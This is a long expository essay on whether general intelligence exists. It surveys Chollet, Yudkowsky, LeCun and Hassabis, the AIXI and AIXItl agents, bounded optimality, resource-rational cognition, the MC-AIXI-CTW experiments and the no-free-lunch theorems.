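In an essay written before 2019, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He cited the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no method beats chance across all possible problems, and described human intelligence as specialised in the problem of being human. He asked whether a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus would learn to use its eight limbs, or even survive for more than a few days.

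Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His main example compares several ways of predicting coin tosses. One rule always gives heads a probability of 73%, which is ideal if the coin has exactly that bias. Laplace's rule of succession starts without any such knowledge. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next head a probability of

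$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}.$$

Laplace's rule puts the probability of heads at 50% before the first toss and at five in six after four heads in a row. Yudkowsky grants that someone who already knows the coin's bias will do better than the rule, but not by much unless the first few tosses matter a lot for survival.

If a coin lands heads 146 times in 200 tosses, Laplace's rule loses about 172 bits in total, 3.7 bits more than the 73% rule. After 20,000 tosses with the same share of heads, the gap is about 7 bits out of more than 16,800. But if the coin lands heads only 7% of the time, the 73% rule keeps losing about 1.8 bits per toss, which is worse than always guessing 50%. The average loss of Laplace's rule soon falls to about 0.4 bits per toss.

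People are more general than Laplace's rule because they can also notice that heads and tails alternate, or that every third toss is a head. A Solomonoff inductor would be more general still. Yudkowsky ranks the methods by how wide a range of environments they can handle, counting only the kinds our universe tends to produce. He thinks Chollet showed that a general learner needs some experience before it can match a specialist, but not that it needs a lot.

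The specialist's advantage looks small in the coin example partly because there is only one number to learn. There is far more to learn in a language or the layout of a city. As further evidence, Yudkowsky mentions AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and passed the best human players within three days. In that time it played millions of games, far more than a person could play in a lifetime. Its learning was fast measured in days but not in games, so anyone comparing agents in simple environments also has to specify which measure they are using.

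In discussing the octopus, Yudkowsky also distinguishes two ways the part of the brain that controls movement might work. It might resemble the fixed 73% rule, which can never learn another bias, or Laplace's rule after 72 heads and 26 tails, which also starts at 73% but changes with new evidence. After another thousand tosses with 70 heads, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 13%, approaching the true 7%. In an unfamiliar environment, a person whose expectations work like Laplace's rule loses a limited number of bits, while a person whose expectations are fixed keeps losing them indefinitely. Yudkowsky says that only evidence can show which description fits the movement areas of the brain. He expects people's deliberate reasoning to be more flexible, since they can learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes.

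### Chollet's objection to a universal measure

In 2019 Chollet gave less weight to the no-free-lunch theorem, noting that it averages over all problems equally, while the problems that arise in our universe are a special selection. He relied more on evidence that people are specialised even within that selection. They have trouble multiplying ten-digit numbers or planning more than a few years ahead. They are excellent at fitting two-dimensional shapes together, much worse with three-dimensional ones, and effectively unable to do it in four dimensions.

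His clearest example is a route-planning puzzle. Given a small number of points on a flat map, people quickly find a route through all of them that is close to the shortest, probably because the task resembles finding one's way around. When researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. A program that scores routes by length needs only a tiny change to reward the longest one. The two tasks are therefore almost equally complex by Kolmogorov's measure, but only the first suits human expectations.

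Chollet compares the mind to the body. Human bodies evolved mainly for life on the savanna, yet people can climb Everest and swim the Channel, but they would die almost anywhere else in the universe. He thinks that human intelligence is general in the same limited sense, and that anyone measuring intelligence has to specify the range of tasks covered. For now, he says, researchers can meaningfully assess intelligence only over the range of tasks that matter to people. He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all agents.

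*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes a related criticism of the universal intelligence measure. Almost all environments have a complexity of more than 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the environments with 100 bits or fewer. A hundred bits is about twelve typed characters. On an ordinary reference machine, the rules of chess take more than that, and so does even a rough model of a kitchen or a conversation. An agent could therefore improve greatly at everyday human tasks while its universal intelligence hardly changed.

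People would not get full credit for their prior knowledge under Chollet's own measure either. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills, so a fair test has to account for what each participant already knows about the world. If a person beat a newly started AIXI because they understood objects and numbers, Chollet would attribute that advantage to prior knowledge. He makes an exception for inborn assumptions about how to learn, which he considers part of intelligence.

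### LeCun and Hassabis

The argument reached a wider audience in December 2025, when the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that people only seem general to themselves. He gave the example of chess, which he said people play badly because they cannot remember and search enough positions. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes his remarks and the response to them.

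Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning. By "general" he meant that a system could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He believes this is approximately true of human brains and large AI models. He also found it remarkable that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

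A few months later, LeCun and three colleagues argued their side at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny having confused the two terms, saying that they use "universal intelligence" in Legg and Hutter's sense and "general intelligence" in Hassabis's, and that people have neither. They argue that even if a brain with unlimited memory could compute anything, which they consider far from obvious, a real brain has limited memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. In their view, people do not notice the problems they cannot handle because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

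Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead. Such a system could learn to outperform people at anything they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that they cannot do. They would measure this ability by how fast the system learns new tasks. By that standard, the opening rounds of a game matter most, which is also when a suitable prior helps most.

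They call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This holds only if the system divides its energy more or less equally. Legg and Hutter give complex environments so little weight that a finite number of simple ones account for nearly the whole score, and a system could concentrate on those. Even these environments may be too hard for any real machine to do well in.

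Goldfeder and colleagues have stronger evidence from existing systems. AlphaFold made large advances in predicting the shapes of proteins because its designers built and trained it for that task. They expect that a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry would do worse at proteins than a specialist, unless it developed specialised parts of its own. But a general learner could specialise after it has seen its tasks, as AIXI does when it discards the environments that its observations have ruled out.

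Chess also counts against the view that people are bound to do best in environments made for them. Computers now beat even the best human players, although people invented the game for other people and have practised it for centuries. Prior knowledge gives people an initial advantage in such an environment, but another player can still surpass them.

### Which of these claims conflict

LeCun and Hassabis both accept that finite systems specialise and that the best human chess is not perfect. They disagree about whether it matters what a brain could learn with unlimited time and memory. Hassabis's standard is easy to meet if it only requires that a machine could run any program, since an old home computer with unlimited extra memory could do that. But learning also requires finding the right program from a reasonable amount of data, which a machine that can run any program may not be able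 to do.

AIXI can have the best average result across environments even if a person does better in a familiar one. Chollet, LeCun and Goldfeder's group say that people are specialised, which is different from saying that people would beat AIXI after equal experience. They also do not claim that an adapted person could extend a lead over AIXI without limit.

Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter about which environments a measure of intelligence should include. No experiment can settle this, and Chollet calls the value of one range of tasks over another subjective. Like Chollet, Goldfeder and colleagues describe people as specialised, but they think human performance is the wrong reference point for systems meant to surpass it, whereas he wants to measure progress in AI against human intelligence.

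Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree about how much experience a general learner needs to match people at human tasks. Chollet thinks developers should build the Core Knowledge assumptions into general AI systems. Yudkowsky sees no reason why a system without human expectations should need decades when it might need only days. Researchers can test these views by counting how many attempts people and programs need, both in tasks where human expectations help and in tasks where they mislead.

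## The view that computing time and memory must count

Counting attempts leaves out how much thinking goes into each one. AIXI's score does not depend on how long it takes to choose an action, while a person playing the same game has only a few seconds to choose and a brain that uses about as much power as a light bulb. On this view, the result mostly reflects the difference in resources.

In the talk *Humans*, Griffiths (2019) likewise objects that the chess matches between Kasparov and Deep Blue ignored the difference in computing resources. Kasparov could evaluate perhaps three moves a second, while Deep Blue could evaluate at least 100,000. Griffiths argues that much of human intelligence consists of using scarce resources well, which such a match does not measure.

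An example from Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* shows how much AIXI benefits when computing time isn't counted. An environment gives the agent an encrypted message and its public key, and rewards it for recovering the original text. The key is the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who finds them can decrypt the message. A very short program can do this by trying every possible factor, so AIXI needs little experience to learn the task. But for a key of ordinary length, the program would run far longer than anyone could wait. AIXI would earn nearly all the reward, while people would earn none, and every computer that has tried has also failed. Hutter calls this separation of learning from computing time a key insight of his theory, though he agrees that time matters in the real world.

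AIXI's supporters do not present it as a practical competitor. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, treat it as a definition of the best behaviour when computation is unlimited, which can guide the design of programs with limited time and memory.

### Why no program can run AIXI

AIXI's formula adds up the weights of all programs that reproduce the history so far. Some programs run for a very long time before they print anything, and others run forever without printing. Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell these apart. A computer can run all programs side by side and add each one's weight when it produces the right history, but nobody can tell how much weight is still missing. In the two-button game, the calculation might favor A after an hour, B after a year and A again after a century.

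Some incomputable quantities can still be approached. A function f is *limit computable* if a program φ produces a series of guesses that settles on the right value:

$$\lim_{k\to\infty}\varphi(x,k)=f(x).$$

One can stop the program at any step k and use its latest guess, but nothing indicates whether that guess is close. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that the standard version of AIXI with an endless future fails even this test, at least for some reference machines. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same expected reward, and a computer that compares ever finer estimates of the two may never establish that they are equal. The other reason is that the usual formula for an endless future assumes the environment will keep responding forever, which no finite calculation can confirm.

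Leike and Hutter fix both problems by rewriting the formula so that it looks ahead one step at a time and by accepting any action whose expected reward is within a small margin ε of the best. With ε = 0.01, for example, an agent may choose either of two actions worth 0.900 and 0.899. This near-optimal version is limit computable, but it is still not computable in the ordinary sense, because nothing in the program's output shows when it has come within the margin.

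Most of the difficulty comes from having to learn. If the agent already knows its environment and a program can compute that environment's probabilities, a program can also find near-optimal actions in finite time. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes another limit-computable agent, whose shortfall from the best possible policy, averaged over time, shrinks towards zero. Neither result limits how long the agent can take to play as well as a person. Hutter describes the convergence as extremely slow and of no direct practical use.

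### Judging an agent by what its machine can do

The economist Herbert Simon called decision-making under such limits *bounded rationality*. His best-known example is satisficing, in which an agent sets a standard in advance and takes the first option that meets it, as a driver might take the first parking space within five minutes' walk. According to Griffiths, Simon left "bounded rationality" undefined to encourage people to think about alternatives to the classical theory.

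In 1995 two computer scientists, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed an exact standard. They start from the perfectly rational agent, which always takes the action with the highest expected value. A chess program that searches every line to the end would find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on the clock. Russell and Subramanian therefore look for the best program, which may be one that never finds the best move:

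$$l_{\mathrm{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E}).$$

Here M is a particular machine, 𝓛_M is the set of programs it can run, and **E** is a set of environments with a probability for each. V is the average score of the actions the machine actually produces while running program l. If the program is still calculating when an action is due, the machine does nothing in that step and the environment moves on. A program that achieves the highest V is *bounded optimal*. Such a program always exists on a machine with finite memory. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a personal computer with eight megabytes, which can hold any of 2^(2²⁶) different programs. At least one of these must have the best expected result in tournament chess, although nobody knows which.

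Russell and Subramanian illustrate the effect of time with three decision methods that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The table shows the value of each method's answer when the method is used on its own and an answer after the deadline is worth nothing.

| Method | Deadline at 3 s | Deadline at 6 s | Deadline at 10 s | Random deadline between 0 and 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
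| 2 seconds, worth 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 5 seconds, worth 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 seconds, worth 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.21 |

Each method is the best choice for one of the fixed deadlines. If people used the quick method and a program used the slow one, people would do better with a three-second deadline and the program would do better with a ten-second one.

AIXI cannot be bounded optimal, because no machine can run it. People may not be bounded optimal either. A human brain may be able to run a much better program than the one it has, and nobody has written down the set of programs a brain could run. Anyone comparing agents must also choose which resource to equalise, since equal time would favour a supercomputer and equal energy would suit a person better.

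### A human shortcut that makes good use of limited computation

Griffiths and the psychologist Falk Lieder apply the same idea to human thinking in what they call *resource-rational analysis*. A researcher specifies a problem, the mental operations available for solving it, and how much time or effort each operation takes. The researcher then works out which strategy best balances expected reward against time and effort, and compares it with what people do.

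Griffiths's main example is people's tendency to overestimate the chance of extreme events such as shark attacks and plane crashes, which is an error under classical theory. Evaluating an action exactly means multiplying the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. There are usually too many outcomes for that, so a person might imagine only a few.

Suppose someone has to decide whether to play Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers. If imagined outcomes occur as often as real ones, a single imagined outcome is harmless five times in six and wrongly suggests playing. Few people would want to spend the time to imagine enough outcomes to be almost certain of including the bullet. It takes 38 for a 99.9% chance that the bullet appears at least once, and 51 for a 99.99% chance. (Griffiths gives 51 for the lower percentage.)

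A result from statistics shows how to manage with fewer imagined outcomes. The estimate varies least when the agent imagines each outcome with a frequency proportional to its probability times the size of its value, ignoring the sign. If surviving is worth 1 and dying is worth −1,000 (invented figures), the two products are 5/6 and 1,000/6, so the agent should imagine death 1,000 times in 1,005. One imagined outcome then leads to the right decision 99.5% of the time, compared with 17% before.

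This way of imagining outcomes over-represents extreme ones, so each value has to be divided by how much its outcome was over-represented. Every imagined outcome then counts as either +167.5 or −167.5 in this example, and the person only needs to notice whether good or bad outcomes come to mind more often. The average is −165.8, the true expected value.

The drawback of the shortcut is that a person who judged the bullet's likelihood by how easily it came to mind would put the chance far above one in six. Griffiths sees people's tendency to overestimate the chance of disasters as a side effect of this kind of strategy. People would not have to calculate the products, because recalling extreme events more readily would have the same effect.

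The mathematics shows that this is a good way to sample when samples are few, but it does not show that brains use it. When another speaker mentioned that people eat too much sugar and fat although they know better, Griffiths agreed that his account did not explain every poor decision. Researchers also risk choosing the mental operations, and the resources each one uses, in a way that makes almost any mistake look sensible.

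None of this helps a person get more reward than AIXI, which has unlimited computation and can add up all the outcomes without shortcuts. But it does mean that a person may be close to the best that a brain can do in a few seconds, even when the answer looks much worse than AIXI's.

### AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle

Hutter outlined a computable agent in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* in 2000 and later named it AIXItl. It considers only policies whose programs are at most l bits long and need at most t steps per action. Along with each action, a program has to give a rating, which is the future reward it expects to earn under the universal prior. AIXItl then works as follows:

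1. Before its first action, it goes through all possible proofs up to a chosen length. It keeps the programs for which it finds a proof that they never rate themselves too highly.
2. It discards the programs that are longer than l bits.
3. Whenever an action is due, it runs every remaining program for up to t steps. A program that does not finish in time gets a rating of zero.
4. It takes the action suggested by the program with the highest rating.

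AIXItl runs about 2^l programs for each action, which takes on the order of t × 2^l time. For l = 100, this is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ times t. If each program ran for only a microsecond, one action would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ years, nearly three million times the age of the universe, and AIXItl would still have considered only very short programs. The search for proofs in the first step usually takes even longer, since proofs tend to be much longer than the programs they describe.

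Hutter proves that AIXItl's rating is always at least as high as that of any program within its limits with a short enough proof that it doesn't overestimate its own rating. The chosen program would therefore earn at least its rating on average under the universal prior. He concludes that if some program can outperform people, AIXItl can too, though it would take longer per action by a very large constant factor.

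The guarantee covers only programs that can justify their choices. A strong poker player may be unable to prove anything about future winnings. A program that copied this player could satisfy the rule by always rating itself at zero, but AIXItl would then prefer any program with a higher rating. So however long it is allowed to run, AIXItl might not play as well as a person who could be copied by a program within its limits. Hutter acknowledges that good programs may lack short proofs, but he doubts that good choices are ever completely separate from their justification. He also notes that AIXItl may switch programs at every step, which is like asking one chess player to continue another's game.

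### When the agent is part of its environment

These proofs treat the agent as separate from its environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the assumption with a man playing a video game, who sees the game only on the screen and affects it only through the controller. A robot, however, is part of its environment. Hutter gives the example of a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly flat and then stops for good. It cannot learn from this mistake, so it needs some built-in ability to look after itself.

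In a further thought experiment, a robot that runs AIXItl can exchange goods worth $1 for goods worth $100. The other trader cannot check such a huge program, so it agrees only if the robot first replaces its program with a few simple lines that carry out the exchange. AIXItl controls the robot's actions but cannot change which program the robot runs, so it never gets the $100, however many times it plays. A tiny program written for this game gets it every time. In a milder version, the other trader cooperates only if the robot's processor stays cool, and AIXItl fails again because it cannot choose to calculate less.

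Defenders reply that a designer could let AIXItl write temporary programs for the robot and restore AIXItl afterwards. They also point out that the tiny program wins only because its author knew the rules. Without that knowledge, a learner that could rewrite itself would probably break itself before learning anything useful. Even so, Hutter's proof leaves out the effects of the computation itself, so his theorem does not show that a robot running AIXItl outperforms every other robot whose program stays within the same limits.

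Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a version of AIXI that treats its own actions as part of the sequence it has to predict. Their environment is one of the simplest possible: the reward always equals the last action, 0 or 1. For some sequences of actions, the modified agent never becomes reliably certain of this rule, although they remark that a person would find such a pattern very easy.

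This is a rare proof that a universal learner can miss something obvious to people, but it applies only when the actions follow a pattern that no program can produce, and the agent might never choose such actions itself. The failure disappears in environments without chance if one rescales the agent's probabilities to add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter favour another version, reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses can include agents as powerful as itself. It has an anytime algorithm, but it still assumes unlimited computation.

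The objection is weak for a card game on a screen. Unless the game has a clock, the player's thinking affects the game only through the keys the player presses.

### Charging hypotheses for their running time

Another way to make time count is to change the measure of simplicity. Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program runs. Leonid Levin's measure Kt adds a charge for it:

$$Kt(x)=\min_p\{\ell(p)+\log_2 t(p)\},$$

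where p ranges over the programs that print x, and t(p) is the number of steps p takes. Each doubling of the running time costs as much as one extra bit of length. For example, a 20-bit program might print a string in 2⁴⁰ steps and a 35-bit program might print the same string in 2¹⁰ steps. By length alone the first is simpler by 15 bits. With the charge for time their totals are 60 and 45, so the second is simpler by 15 bits. Hutter mentions that the digits of π have both kinds of program, some short and slow and others long and fast.

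Unlike K, Kt is computable, because a search can stop once every remaining program must have a higher total of length and log running time than the best one found. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *speed prior* applies a similar time penalty to prediction. Among programs of the same length, one that takes twice as long gets half the weight, so a learner with this prior assigns higher probability to worlds that are quick to compute.

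These measures count the environment's running time but not the agent's computing time. In the encryption example, the environment only has to encrypt a message and check an answer, which any laptop can do in a fraction of a second. The environment therefore remains simple under Kt, and an agent with unlimited computation would still beat everyone. An equal contest would also need a time limit for the agent.

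### MC-AIXI-CTW and its small games

Veness and colleagues built the first approximation to AIXI that could learn several games on an ordinary computer. They replaced both halves of AIXI's formula with faster methods.

For prediction, their agent uses *context tree weighting*. Its hypotheses are trees that predict the next bit from the most recent ones. One tree might use only the last bit, and another might also use several earlier bits if the last bit was a 1. Each branch ends with a count of how often a 0 or a 1 came next. The method averages the predictions of all such trees up to a fixed depth, between 32 and 96 bits in these games, and a mathematical shortcut computes this average exactly without listing the trees. Smaller trees get more weight, which preserves AIXI's preference for simplicity, but the agent can learn only patterns that show up in its recent history.

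To plan, the agent uses *Monte Carlo tree search*. It plays out hundreds or thousands of imagined futures with its learned model, explores the promising ones more often, and chooses the action with the best average result. AIXI's formula, by contrast, covers every possible future. In noughts and crosses there are 9 actions and 19,683 possible observations at each step, so looking nine steps ahead would involve more than 10⁴⁷ futures.

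The agent did not know the rules of any game and received only strings of bits. Veness and colleagues first let it learn while taking many random actions, then switched these off and measured its average reward over 5,000 steps. The table shows the five games for which the highest possible average is easiest to establish. Veness and colleagues give this maximum for poker, and for the other games it follows from the rules if each new round starts at random.

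| Game | Steps of experience | Search time per action | Average reward | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of four cells, with no view of one's position | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 × 4 grid, with no view of one's position | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tiger behind one of two doors | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.25 |
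| Kuhn poker, with three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.056 |

In the tiger game, the agent can give up a small amount of reward to listen before it opens a door. Its average reward is above the maximum because the maximum is an expected value, which an average over 5,000 steps can exceed by chance.

In this version of rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays at random, except that after winning with rock it always plays rock again. A player can exploit this by playing scissors whenever the opponent's move is random. Scissors does as well as any other choice against a random move, and one time in three it loses to rock, which makes the next round a certain win with paper. These certain wins make up a quarter of all rounds, and the player breaks even on the rest, for an average score of 0.25 per round. The agent reached this average without being told in advance about the opponent's habit.

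Veness and colleagues also report near-optimal play in a small cheese maze, an extended tiger game and noughts and crosses against a random opponent. Noughts and crosses took half a million steps. Their agent matched or beat two other learning programs, U-Tree and Active-LZ, in every game where they could compare the programs.

The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ possible states, in which the player sees only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors.

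No people took part, so these results cannot show whether the agent learns faster or slower than a person. A person would need more than nine months without a break to play five million steps of poker at five seconds each, but most people already know about cards. The scores also leave out the agent's losses while it was learning. Legg and Veness later tested the agent on a sampled version of the universal intelligence test, again without human participants.

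Veness and colleagues describe two main weaknesses of the method. It would need an impossible amount of experience to handle real images or sound, since no small tree can predict them. It also cannot plan far enough ahead to tell when exploring is worthwhile, so its designers had to make it try random actions.

Later researchers addressed parts of this. A 2022 approximation describes the past with features written in logic instead of recent bits, and it learned to control simulated epidemics on large contact networks. Self-AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter discuss, also predicts its own future behaviour, so it only has to plan one step ahead. Its theory assumes that the agent's possible policies include an optimal one.

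## Does a preference for simple environments escape the no-free-lunch theorems?

The no-free-lunch theorems prove that all algorithms perform equally well on average when every possible problem counts the same. Chollet once cited them against the idea of general intelligence. If the universal intelligence measure weighted all environments equally, AIXI, a person and an agent that acts at random would all get the same score. Legg and Hutter's measure avoids this by giving simple environments more weight. That doesn't settle how much a learner gains from preferring simple environments, or whether anything justifies the preference.

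### What the two original theorems assume

David Wolpert published the first theorems in the 1990s. They concern supervised learning, in which a learner sees some examples with their correct labels and has to label the rest. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, restate the main result for a finite set of examples and two possible labels:

$$\underset{D,\;S}{\text{average}}\ \ \mathrm{err}(A;\,D,\,S)=\frac{1}{2}\quad\text{for every algorithm }A.$$

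Here D is the true relationship between examples and labels, which may involve chance. S is a sample of labelled examples, fewer than the total number of possible examples. The algorithm derives a rule from S, and err is the probability that this rule mislabels an example outside S. The average is taken over every possible D and the samples each may produce. The important assumption is that D is uniformly distributed, meaning every D is equally probable. Wolpert's own version requires only the labels to be uniform, so some examples may turn up more often than others.

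*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a version of the no-free-lunch theorem for any number of labels. With ten labels, such as the digits 0 to 9, every algorithm is wrong on 90% of the examples it has not seen, averaged equally over all possible labelings.

The second theorem is about search. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider algorithms that look for a good value of an unknown function. In the finite version, the function f maps a set of points X to a set of values Y, and the algorithm tries one new point after another. Let T_a(f) be the list of values that algorithm a finds, in order, and let M be any score that depends only on this list, such as the number of tries before the highest value appears. Then for any two algorithms a and b,

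$$\frac{1}{|Y|^{|X|}}\sum_{f}M\bigl(T_a(f)\bigr)=\frac{1}{|Y|^{|X|}}\sum_{f}M\bigl(T_b(f)\bigr).$$

This is again an average over all |Y|^|X| possible functions, with each counted equally. The result implies that an algorithm that moves towards higher values takes as long, on average, to find the highest one as an algorithm that moves towards lower values.

### Three points, two of them visible

A small example shows how the first theorem works. Suppose a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of three points, and a learner sees the first two values and predicts the third. There are eight such functions. For any two visible values, exactly two functions fit, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, so any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. Every learner is therefore right for four of the eight functions, or half the time if all eight are equally likely.

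Now suppose the constant functions, 000 and 111, have probability 1/4 each and the other six have 1/12 each. After two equal values, one learner predicts a third equal value and another predicts a change. After two unequal values, both predict 0.

| Function | Equal weights | Unequal weights | "Same again" | "Change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1/8 | 1/4 | right | wrong |
| 001 | 1/8 | 1/12 | wrong | right |
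| 010 | 1/8 | 1/12 | right | right |
| 011 | 1/8 | 1/12 | wrong | wrong |
| 100 | 1/8 | 1/12 | right | right |
| 101 | 1/8 | 1/12 | wrong | wrong |
| 110 | 1/8 | 1/12 | wrong | right |
| 111 | 1/8 | 1/4 | right | wrong |
| **Share right, equal weights** | | | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Share right, unequal weights** | | | 2/3 | 1/3 |

With the unequal weights, "same again" is right with probability 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/4 = 2/3, and "change" with probability 4 × 1/12 = 1/3. The difference comes entirely from the cases where the two visible values are equal, in which "same again" is right three times in four and "change" one time in four. In the other third of cases the visible values differ, and either guess is right half the time, which adds 1/6 to both totals.

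Finally, suppose that only 001 and 110 can occur. The third digit then always differs from the first two, so a preference for the simplest continuation, which predicts a repeat, fails every time. Someone who knew that only these two strings were possible would never make a mistake.

### Legg's reply to Edmonds

Edmonds argued in 2006 that the no-free-lunch theorem makes a universal definition of intelligence impossible. Legg replied in his doctoral thesis that the theorem does not apply to the universal intelligence measure, because the measure's weights on environments follow Occam's razor and are far from uniform.

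This reply is correct about the theorem's assumption, but the conclusion can hold even when the assumption fails. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, warns that a non-uniform distribution does not by itself show which search algorithm to use. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) credits Igel and Toussaint with the exact condition: all search algorithms perform equally well by every performance measure if and only if any two functions whose values differ only in order are equally probable.

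The unequal weights in the three-point example meet this condition, since 001, 010 and 100 all have the same probability, and so do 011, 101 and 110. The weights that helped a learner predict therefore don't help a searcher find the highest value. If the function is constant, the first try finds the highest value. If there is a single 1, finding it takes 2 tries on average, and if there are two 1s, finding one of them takes 4/3. Each number of 1s, from zero to three, has a total probability of 1/4, so every searcher needs 4/3 tries on average, regardless of the order in which it tries the points.

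Everitt and colleagues prove that the universal weights 2^(−K) do not meet the condition once there are enough points. Their proof uses functions that are 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. If the 1 is at the first point, a program of fixed length can describe the function, however many points there are. But with a million points, at least one position for the 1 requires a program of 19 bits or more, because there are too few shorter programs to cover every position. If the first function took, say, 10 bits, it would have at least 512 times the weight of the function with the 1 at that position, although both contain the same values. A searcher can use this difference by trying points with short descriptions first. This proof extends Legg's reply to search.

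### How much simplicity helps in prediction

Lattimore and Hutter describe simplicity as a universal bias. It favours problems with some structure over random ones, but in their view it does not favour one kind of structure over another. In their example, a sky that has been blue for 1,000 years is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue under a uniform distribution over its possible colours.

A uniform distribution also puts nearly all its weight on functions without a pattern. Fewer than one function in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the full list of its values. Lattimore and Hutter consider predicting patternless functions no more interesting than predicting coin flips.

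Lattimore and Hutter prove two results for learners that favour simplicity. In the first, problems are drawn from Solomonoff's prior, and the learner sees the labels of all but a fixed number of points. If the total number of points is large enough, some learner is wrong less than half the time. The proof resembles the three-point example. When every visible label is 1, the learner predicts 1 for the rest. The function that is 1 everywhere always keeps at least a fixed share of the prior, while the combined share of the other functions that fit the visible labels shrinks towards zero as the number of points grows. Otherwise, the learner guesses all 0s or all 1s, whichever does better on average. They call this result "extremely weak", since the error rate could be just below one half.

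Their second result applies to each function f separately. The learner picks the simplest function that fits all the visible labels and uses it to predict the others. If there are many points, and a small fraction θ of them, chosen at random, have visible labels, the learner's error rate is at most about

$$\frac{2\,KM(f)}{n\,\theta},$$

where n is the number of points and KM(f) is a close relative of Kolmogorov complexity, also in bits. For a function of 500 bits, a million points and visible labels for 1% of them, this gives 1,000/10,000, or 10%. (The full formula also contains constants, which Lattimore and Hutter estimate at 100 to 500 bits each.) For a function without a pattern, KM(f) is about a million bits and the formula says nothing useful.

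The choice of visible labels matters too. In another of their examples, 16 points are written in binary from 0000 to 1111, and each point's label is its first digit. A learner shown only the first eight labels sees eight 0s, so it will probably predict 0 for all the remaining points and get every one wrong. If it saw a random selection of labels instead, it would probably find the rule. People shown only the first eight labels might well make the same mistake.

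The second result gives a much stronger guarantee than the first when the function is simple and the examples are varied. But its learner is incomputable, so no program that plays against a person has this guarantee.

### Why the gain can be smaller in search

A function can be simple to describe and still hard to search. Everitt and colleagues again use the example of functions with a single 1, which they call needles in a haystack. Every wrong try returns 0 and gives no hint about where the 1 is. If all positions are equally likely, any searcher needs (|X| + 1)/2 tries on average.

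Under the universal distribution the positions are not equally likely, but this helps only up to a point. To describe one of these functions, a program needs a fixed number of bits plus about log₂|X| bits for the position. Each therefore has a weight of at least c/|X|, where c is a constant that does not depend on the number of points. There are |X| such functions, so their total weight never falls below c, and it follows that

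$$\text{average number of tries}\ \ge\ c\cdot\frac{|X|+1}{2}.$$

If c were one in a thousand (an invented figure), every searcher would need at least 500 tries on average among a million points. This includes the ideal searcher that plans perfectly with the universal distribution, which is incomputable. So even with a preference for simplicity, the average number of tries grows in proportion to the number of points.

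Computable searchers face a second limit. For any search program, another short program can run it on every possible function and pick the one where it does worst. That function's description is therefore only slightly longer than the search program, and the function keeps a fixed share of the weight as the number of points grows. But this share may be tiny. Everitt and colleagues put it at around 2^(−100) for a search program of 100 bits, in which case the second limit requires more than one try only if there are more than about 10³⁰ points. They warn against reading too much into the second limit, and neither limit rules out large differences between searchers.

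These results are relevant to AIXI because it has to choose actions as well as predict. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind any of a thousand doors. AIXI, a person and a player who opens new doors at random all need 500.5 tries on average. If another person hid the prize, a human player might do better, since people may know something about where others like to hide things.

### Hibbard's finite version of the intelligence measure

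The theorems so far cover labels and search, not the rewards that Legg and Hutter's measure uses. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) proves a similar result for a finite version of the measure. He replaces Turing machines with machines that have a fixed number of internal states. The current state and the agent's action determine the next state, observation and reward. Hibbard thinks a finite model may suit our universe, citing an estimate that the universe contains at most 10⁹⁰ bits of information.

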